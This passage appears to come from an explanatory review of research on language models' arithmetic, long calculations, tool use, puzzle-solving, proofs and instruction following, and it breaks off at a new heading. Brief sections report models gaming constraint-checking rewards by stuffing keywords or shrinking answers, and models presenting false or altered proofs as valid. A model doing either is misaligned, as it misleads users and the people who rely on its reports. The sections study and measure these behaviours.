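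The effect may also be peculiar to Qwen. Gemma and Llama did not show it, and adding spaces so that Llama processed one digit at a time made no difference. But both models got most products wrong, so they may have been too inaccurate for a pattern to appear. Among the Qwen models, the effect did not increase with accuracy, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right and showed the effect much less.

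### Frontier models on four-digit products

The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article about Bai and colleagues' work, claims that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication. But the networks in the study were tiny, with 2 to 12 layers. For evidence about large models, Bai and colleagues cited earlier work on GPT-4 and Llama, and noted that newer commercial models that multiply correctly may be using tools. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 4% on four-digit products without written steps and 77% with them.

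In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 newer models on 1,000 four-digit products. They turned off reasoning, showed each model ten examples with answers, and told it to reply with just the number. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%.

These scores depend on the set-up. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service and 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves. Without the ten examples it scored zero. For most models, the researchers began the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for steps. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 do not allow this, so the researchers discarded any reply that contained reasoning. Discarding those replies may have raised the two models' scores, because a model is more likely to write out steps on harder problems.

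The press claim was wrong about models that can write out steps, since GPT-5 could multiply much longer numbers in 2025 when it reasoned at length. For models that have to answer immediately, the claim was roughly true of GPT-5.2, exaggerated for Claude Opus 4.5 and false for GPT-5.5. Baherwani and colleagues chose four digits because most models could already do three, while five were beyond frontier models without written steps. With written steps, the best models were getting 20-digit products exactly right by late 2026.

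### Filler tokens

Irrelevant text between the question and the answer, such as "1 2 3 4", can give a model extra passes through the network without any written steps. The network processes each of these tokens, called filler tokens, in full, and later tokens can use the results, so the model can do more calculations in parallel. But unlike written steps, filler tokens that are the same for every question cannot record intermediate results, and they do not increase the number of operations the model can do in sequence before answering.

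*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt first counted to 300 or repeated the problem five times. The gain was larger on expressions with five to seven arithmetic operations, where counting to 100 raised the model's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. Filler may therefore help mainly with arithmetic, which many of the competition problems also require.

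Baherwani and colleagues found that adding a count to 100 as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on four-digit products from 71.8% to 81.8%. Filler placed before the question hardly helped, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question. Qwen3-235B's results are a reason for caution, however. When it saw no examples, filler raised its score by 3 to 4 points, and the gain remained when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question, so the model cannot have used them to do part of the multiplication.

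Filler can also lower scores. Counting as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. With a list of animals as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's score on four-digit products fell from 90.6% to zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

### How much a model can work out at once

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt's results put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon without written steps at roughly three to four minutes on competition mathematics, with each problem repeated five times. The human times are the model's own estimates of how long a strong high-school competitor would need. One problem in this range asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, and the model correctly answered 105. It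 got another wrong, which asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. (There are eight.)

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended this work to 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and prevented them from reasoning in writing before answering. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the time humans take on a task. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

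GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. The two studies used different tasks, so this result does not mean that progress had stopped since Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the models, the horizon doubled about every 373 days, roughly half the rate that the evaluator METR had found for software tasks with written reasoning. If the trend continues, the horizon will be about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

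The trend is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for some benchmarks. Using only measured times gave a similar trend, as did leaving out any one model. A second measure, which replaces human time with the number of tokens that the reasoning model o3-mini needs to solve a problem, doubled every 437 days.

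It is also unclear how much of the horizon reflects reasoning, because a model can answer some of the questions by recalling facts. But models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer immediately, so Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

A three-minute horizon is a poor guide to arithmetic in particular. The human times allow for a calculator, so multiplying two ten-digit numbers would count as a task of a few seconds. Without written steps, that multiplication is far beyond these models.

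## Long calculations with written steps and tools

A model that writes out its steps can break the multiplication of two ten-digit numbers into a hundred single-digit products and the additions that combine them. It can work through the columns one at a time, writing the digit and carry for each, and start the answer only after finishing them all.

Long calculations are still difficult because every step has to be right, and the model has to find the digits for each step in a longer and longer text. The working also has to fit within the model's output token limit.

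### Step accuracy and length

The formula for close carries applies to any chain of independent steps. If *p* is now the chance of getting a step right, and the model never goes back to correct a mistake, it gets *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99.9% per step, a 1,000-step calculation comes out right 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it comes out right 90% of the time. The number of steps that the model completes half the time is

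*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

which is about 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. On a test of single steps, these two models would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

They also measured how long real models can keep a running total correct. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn it received one word and had to look up the number and add it to the total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, so any mistake was a failure to carry out the steps. When models had to reply with just the total, nearly all of them got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in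 more than half of its runs.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but here it fell as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the way it has been going, so the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong totals is another wrong total.

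Larger models were as susceptible to earlier errors as smaller ones, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. A simpler explanation is that they worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason.

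In the final experiment, models that could reason received many words at once. The table gives the longest list that each model added up correctly at least 80% of the time, and the error rate per word that this length would imply if the formula held.

| Model | Words in one turn | Implied errors per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
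| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. Reasoning models can add a list in separate groups and combine the subtotals, so their figures measure strictly successive steps less well than they seem to.

### Frontier models on 220 sums and products

On October 31, 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems. These were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. The frontier models ran at a high reasoning setting, without tools, and could write up to 32,768 tokens.

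| Model | Sums, 10–100 digits (60) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) | Total (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |

A 20-digit product involves 400 single-digit products, and the best models got all of them right. The 1,000-digit sums are simpler but longer, and the token limit leaves about 33 tokens for each column. Nine of Gemini's 13 failures came from running out of tokens, as did most failures of the open models. Such a failure is at least obvious to the user. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out, so their wrong answers were complete, and these differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

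Each model tried each problem once, so the difference between 217 and 216 could easily be chance. A perfect score doesn't rule out occasional errors, because a model that fails on 2.5% of products would still have about a 5% chance of getting 120 in a row right.

### A guarantee instead of a score

A larger sample would lower that 2.5%, but no sample of problems can bring it to zero. Mohsenvand therefore prefers a guarantee, which his system, Sketchpad, provides by restricting what the model can read. Sketchpad uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can read images, with extra training. The problem is laid out on a grid. Ordinary software shows the model one column at a time, writes down the result, and moves to the next column. The model sees nothing else, not even its own earlier steps.

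In an addition problem, each column has three cells that hold a carry (blank or 1), a top digit and a bottom digit (each blank or 0 to 9), so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible columns. Longer sums repeat these same columns, so by induction a model that answers all 242 correctly adds numbers of any length correctly. If the grid is right so far, the next column is one of the 242, so the model's output is right and the grid stays right. Including subtraction, multiplication and division brings the total to 2,446 cases, which also suffice for square roots and greatest common divisors.

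The model passed all 2,446 cases in a check that took three and a half minutes on a laptop. Mohsenvand also recorded the gap between the correct output's score and the next highest score. The smallest gap was 3.02, so changes of less than 1.51 in the scores, such as rounding differences between chips, would not alter the result. Sketchpad then solved all 220 problems in the comparison.

A finite set of tests cannot establish that a chain of thought will stay correct on longer problems. Each step can depend on all the earlier ones, so the text before it is always new, and a longer problem produces texts that no test has covered. Mohsenvand proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a possible network that passes them all and makes an error on a longer calculation. The proof uses networks constructed for the purpose, so it does not show that frontier models fail in this way.

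The guarantee covers only the model's part. Ordinary code lays out the grid and chooses the order of the steps, and it could also do the sum for someone who only wants the answer. Sketchpad shows that a network can do the digit work reliably. Turning a question into a calculation can still go wrong, and a version trained for conversation set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems.

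### The zero-error horizon

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tests ordinary models exhaustively, without restricting what they read. Sato measures each model's zero-error horizon, the largest size *n* up to which it solves every problem. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers.

| Task | GPT-5.2's horizon | First failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,414, answered 10,314 |
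| Is the number of 1s in a string odd or even? | 4 characters | 11000, answered odd |
| Do the parentheses balance? | 10 characters | an 11-character string, answered yes |
| Fewest colours for a network of points | 4 points | needs 2 colours, answered 3 |

No string of 11 parentheses can balance, because 11 is an odd number.

These results are mostly about immediate answers. The multiplication prompt gave the problem and asked for only the integer, the model had no tools, and Sato presents the horizon as a guide to mental arithmetic. This fits the low score that Baherwani and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. So the failure on 127 × 82 seems to reflect how the model answers by default, rather than an inability to do the calculation. The failure on parentheses is harder to explain this way, because GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version that reasons, also often gave the wrong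 answer when Sato put the question to it through its website in January 2026. Sato ran this trial informally and did not state an error rate.

A horizon can reveal errors that are not visible in an average. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both get 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the 32B model gets 34 × 29 wrong, while the 72B model makes no mistakes up to 42 × 42. The measure is also unstable, because a single mistake on a small problem can lower it sharply. Changing the wording of the prompt moved Qwen2.5-14B's horizon from 26 to 43. A horizon of 126 therefore guarantees only the 15,876 products up to 126 × 126, and only under the exact prompt tested. In Sketchpad, the listed cases are the steps of every longer problem, but a model that can multiply 126 by 126 may still get 127 × 82 wrong.

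### How tools fail

The length of a number hardly matters if the model calls a calculator and copies the result correctly, but Bie and colleagues found that it did not always do so. Sato points out that a model may skip the tool for small numbers because the calculation looks easy, or to save calls and space in the context window. It can then make errors in calculations like 127 × 82.

A model can also call a tool and still fail. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) lists failures that include choosing the wrong tool, mistyping the request, rounding the result badly, and ignoring a correct result in the next step. The mix of errors changes with model size. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), models with fewer than 14 billion parameters mostly sent unfinished expressions, such as "45 * 67 * 89 *", or asked a calculator to solve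 a puzzle that needed a program. Frontier models wrote valid programs, and when they still failed on the harder problems, it was mostly because the program did the wrong thing, such as sorting a list in descending instead of ascending order.

The interpreter computes whatever the program specifies, so it cannot correct a mistaken plan. *From Proof to Program* (2025) had GPT-5 rate the errors in solutions written with and without a code interpreter. With the interpreter, models made fewer arithmetic and algebra errors, but nearly all of them used faulty logic and made unjustified assumptions more often, and fewer solutions were free of errors. GPT-5 was the only judge, and it rated the reasoning in the solutions rather than the final answers.

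Language models appear to copy a string by finding an earlier place where the few characters they have just written also appear, then writing what came next, rather than by counting their way through the string. This works for random text, where a short run of characters rarely occurs twice. In a repetitive string, many places match, so the model can continue from the wrong one. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce strings made of two symbols, even when the strings were well within their context windows. The models failed more often on strings with more exact repetitions.

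Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the same contrast in *Copying Under Repetition*. Frontier models copied random letters almost perfectly, but with long runs of one letter they often stopped too early or went on too long. This suggests that a model will usually copy a long product with random-looking digits correctly, but is more likely to miscopy results with long rows of zeros or repeating decimals. Guo and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network can copy any string up to a chosen length if it encodes position suitably, so the weakness is not inherent in the design. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) recommends having the tool write long data straight to a file, so that the model never retypes it.

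### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known argument that long calculations expose a failure to reason. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made longer at will. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The model had to list every move without using tools.

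Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could solve small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped as the puzzles got larger and eventually fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general problem-solving ability.

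Lawsen (2025) blames the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. In one of the other puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. On the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argues that each listed move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models stopped before reaching the limit, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

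In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Their best evidence is that with eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on length could matter. The models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Writing a program for the tower puzzle shows little about whether a model can follow the solution, because the solution is famous and probably in the training data.

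Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep answers short, but the model still failed from about eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, it did far better than the Apple results had suggested, and reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Lawsen was therefore right about the river crossing, but output limits explain only part of the failure in the Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports the conclusion about the Tower of Hanoi. In its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 also got to about seven or eight disks, and none of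 the answers was cut off.

Sinha and colleagues offer a third reading, in which the models evidently have the correct plan, because they begin by following it, but fail to execute it. That seems closer to the evidence, but the error rate per move is not constant. Something about the larger puzzles makes each move less reliable. A constant rate that typically produces the first mistake at move 40 would also spoil about four in ten solutions to the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

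Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed most of what changes with size. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and called it separately for each move. Every call contained the strategy, the last move and the current position, and nothing else. The error rate per move then stayed about the same however many disks there were. Software discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, and repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a model is right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the chance that the right answer wins by *k* votes is

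1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If the model makes one error in a thousand moves, voting with *k* = 3 reduces the rate to about one in a billion. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Voting fails if the model keeps making the same error on the same move, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. The experiment gave the model the strategy, so it shows that a model can execute a known plan for a very long time, but not whether it could have found the plan.

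Later models do better without such help. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on block-stacking puzzles, another of the four kinds in the Apple study, and its reasoning lengthens in proportion to the plan instead of shrinking. Adding two 300-digit numbers column by column takes more steps than the eight-disk tower, and in October 2026 GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together got 37 of 40 such sums right. The steps in a sum are simpler than those in a puzzle, but a few hundred written steps are no longer enough to make the best models' accuracy collapse.

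## Word problems and proofs

To do a sum, a model only has to follow a fixed procedure. To solve a word problem, it first has to work out from a description which calculation to do. To write a proof, it may need an argument that nobody has written down before. Models did poorly at both word problems and proofs in tests in 2024 and 2025, and some researchers concluded that language models only imitate reasoning.

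### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Since 2021, researchers have tested mathematical reasoning with GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school word problems. The problems are public, so a high score could come partly from memory. To test this, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, and another set by adding a clause that does not.

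In one of these last problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
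| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching each question to similar ones from training and copying the steps.

The drop in scores from new names and numbers is the weakest part of the evidence. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the study's statistical test allowed for only one set of questions, although there were two. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's loss of 4.3 points could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the objection but concede that, on its assumptions, their results are not significant. They also note that 21 of the 25 models did better on the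 original problems than on the new versions. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier, nearly all the models would drop together.

Irrelevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, and chance cannot explain the drop. Showing models solved examples of the same problem without the irrelevant clause helped some a lot and others hardly at all. Some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable, though. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer ignores the donation, but a person might well assume that it was mentioned for a reason. The study did not test people, so it can't show how many would make the same mistake. Other errors are harder to excuse. When o1-preview was given today's prices and told that they were 10% lower last year, it took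 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Even within the study, the newest model was the least affected. o1-preview lost 15 points to irrelevant clauses, half as much as GPT-4o, and two extra relevant clauses did not lower its score. In the more recent *Humanity's First Exam*, changes to names, order and layout no longer affected the best models much on mathematical questions if they had room to reason. The exam did not measure the effect of irrelevant clauses separately, so it is less clear how much of that weakness remains.

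### From olympiad proofs to open problems

A program can mark the final answer to a word problem, but a model can sometimes get that answer right by guessing or by faulty reasoning, whereas a proof has to be valid at every step. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) was the first evaluation of full written proofs on problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. It tested 11 of the best reasoning models available. Such models already did very well in competitions that mark only the final answer, but nearly all of the 11 earned less than 5% of the marks for their proofs.

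That result became outdated within months. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, who run the testing platform MathArena, evaluated models on several proof competitions, including two in which the official juries graded the models' work. They have since stopped using them all, partly because the best models' scores had become too high to be informative, and MathArena now uses questions from new research papers (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

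In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

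OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the system found the proof. OpenAI did not know whether flows stay smooth or can break down, so it asked different groups of agents to prove each possibility. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and later passed on the most useful ideas from each group. The successful group, with around 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean and checking it.

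The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, which is about four million times the token limit in Mohsenvand's arithmetic test.

The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The main dispute is whether it solves the intended problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Williams reports that Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November. On the same day, Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

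Nobody can check 17 million lines by reading them. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how mathematicians established that the proof is correct:

- The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had confirmed that the wording was right.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
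- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

These checks establish that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why. Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

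The proof also does not show what a model can do alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it without him. This objection is weaker for the Navier–Stokes proof because the agents found the argument, although people chose the problem, distributed the agents and passed ideas between groups.

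### False claims and unfinished proofs

A proof in ordinary language still needs an expert reader, and the amount to read is growing fast. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts that on October 6, 2026 alone, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. A model saves its readers a great deal of work if it reports that it could not finish a proof, instead of confidently presenting a flawed one and leaving them to find the flaw.

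*BrokenMath* (2025) altered theorems so that they were false but plausible, then asked models to prove them. Models accepted the false theorem more often when the original problem was too hard for them. Several remedies made this less common, but none eliminated it.

Dekoninck and colleagues run a harder version called BrokenArXiv. Since August 2026, it has used claims that a recent paper has refuted, such as a disproved conjecture. They ask the model to try to prove each claim. The model gets no points for claiming to have proved it, one for proving something different without saying so, two for admitting that it changed the statement or could not prove it, and three for pointing out that the claim is false. If the altered statement is still plainly false, the model gets at most one point. A model that always said it could not prove the claim would score 66.7%.

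The table gives scores on BrokenArXiv and two other MathArena tests, one that requires the final answer to a research question and one that requires a formal proof in Lean. The first two columns are from October 2026 and the last is from September.

| Model | Research questions | Response to false claims | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
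| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

Gemini's 39.8% is an average of 1.19 points out of three, so at least 40% of its responses must have earned less than two points. Those responses claimed to prove either the false statement or an altered version of it. Yet Gemini did better than Claude on the research questions, so mathematical skill does not guarantee that a model will recognise or admit failure.

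OpenAI's models do much better. GPT-6 Astra presented no false proofs in 168 responses to the August claims. Its true rate of false proofs may not be zero, but it is probably below 2%. Astra identified the claim as false in 77 responses. In the other 91, it failed to recognise that the claim was false but said that it could not prove it, which is a milder fault than presenting a false proof. On the August research questions, it presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses.

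These figures depend on the prompt. Asking a model to try to prove a claim implies that the claim is true, whereas a careful mathematician might ask it to prove or disprove the claim. Dekoninck and colleagues chose the leading version to see how often a model bluffs. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched a human's on 95 of 100 sampled responses.

Writing every proof in Lean would remove the need to trust the model, but the last column of the table shows why this is not yet routine. The best model proved fewer than half of the 53 statements, which a reviewer had selected because their proofs seemed feasible in Lean. Without that selection, models scored close to zero. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by only six proofs, so the gap may not mean much. The attempts were also modest, since the four models in the table cost an average of about $1 to $11.50 per problem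 across MathArena's tests, which buys a tiny fraction of the work that went into the Navier–Stokes proof.

### Why skill at proofs does not fix sums

A system that proves theorems can fail many times, as long as it succeeds once and something can recognise the success. If one attempt in a thousand produces a correct proof and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is

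1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Lean then picks out the correct proof. Real agents are not independent, because they share ideas and may share blind spots, but the calculation shows how a very unreliable prover can become a reliable one. By contrast, a user who asks a model to do a sum once gets one answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, that answer has a 90% chance of being right, however likely the model would be to produce a correct answer in thousands of attempts.

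Checking each step matters even more in a long proof. If a model wrote 17 million lines in one go and averaged one mistake per million lines, the chance of no mistakes would be about e⁻¹⁷, or one in 24 million. Lean checks each step, so the model can correct mistakes as it goes. There is also usually more than one way to prove a theorem, so an agent can abandon an approach that fails, whereas a sum has only one correct answer.

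A model could check its own sums, for example by casting out nines, an old method that compares remainders after division by 9. In the example 48275 + 31946, the two numbers leave remainders of 8 and 5, which add up to 13, so the answer should leave a remainder of 4. The correct answer, 80221, does. The answer with the missed carry, 80121, leaves 3, which exposes the mistake. But the check takes extra steps, and a model that has to answer immediately cannot write them down. On a 1,000-digit sum, the check is itself a long calculation in which the model can make another mistake.

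Models that write proofs also seldom have to do long arithmetic themselves. OpenAI's agents and the models tested on MathArena's research questions could run code, but Mohsenvand's arithmetic test did not allow tools.

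## Following many instructions at once

A constraint is a single checkable requirement, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A request might combine three of them by asking for a summary that has at most 100 words, uses three bullet points and mentions the price. As in a long sum, each part is easy, but the answer is right only if every part is right.

### How models learn to follow instructions

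A model trained only to predict text may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches the model to follow requests. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) traces it to two early projects. FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, was trained on more than 60 tasks, each described in ordinary language. It then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it had not been trained on. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then on people's ratings of its own answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

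Developers now also train models using programs that check constraints. The model writes several answers to a request, a program checks each one, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The model may learn to satisfy the program and neglect the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to work out the best price for a flower shop and include certain keywords. The model filled its answer with the keywords. When Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the same kind of constraints in *LIFT*, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 while its reward reached the maximum. Answers did not shrink this way when the reward also depended on content.

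### Marking by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first standard test, usually called IFEval. It has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types, such as using no commas or writing at least a certain number of words. A short program checks each type, so no person or other language model has to mark the responses.

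A program that checks answers can reject one that follows the instruction. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails. IFEval therefore also reports a loose score, which counts an answer as correct if it passes after the program removes the bold marks, the first line or the last line. This can count wrong answers as correct, since removing a line may bring an answer that is too long under its word limit.

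Under strict marking in 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints, and every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts. By 2025 even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, and Pyatkin and colleagues considered the test saturated, meaning the top scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the models. Developers often train models on the same 25 types of constraint that the test uses, so Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned those types rather than the general skill.

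Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test how well models follow unfamiliar constraints. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The new constraints are also harder, so unfamiliarity is probably not the only reason for the low scores. Still, a model the team trained scored 92.2% on IFEval, whose constraint types were in its training data, but only 44.6% on IFBench, whose constraint types were not.

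The best models' scores on IFBench still differed widely in May 2026, according to Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 60%, although it was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on a broader index of ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, suggests that developers put more effort into coding and tool use, and that progress in those areas seldom improves precise instruction following.

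### One constraint or all of them

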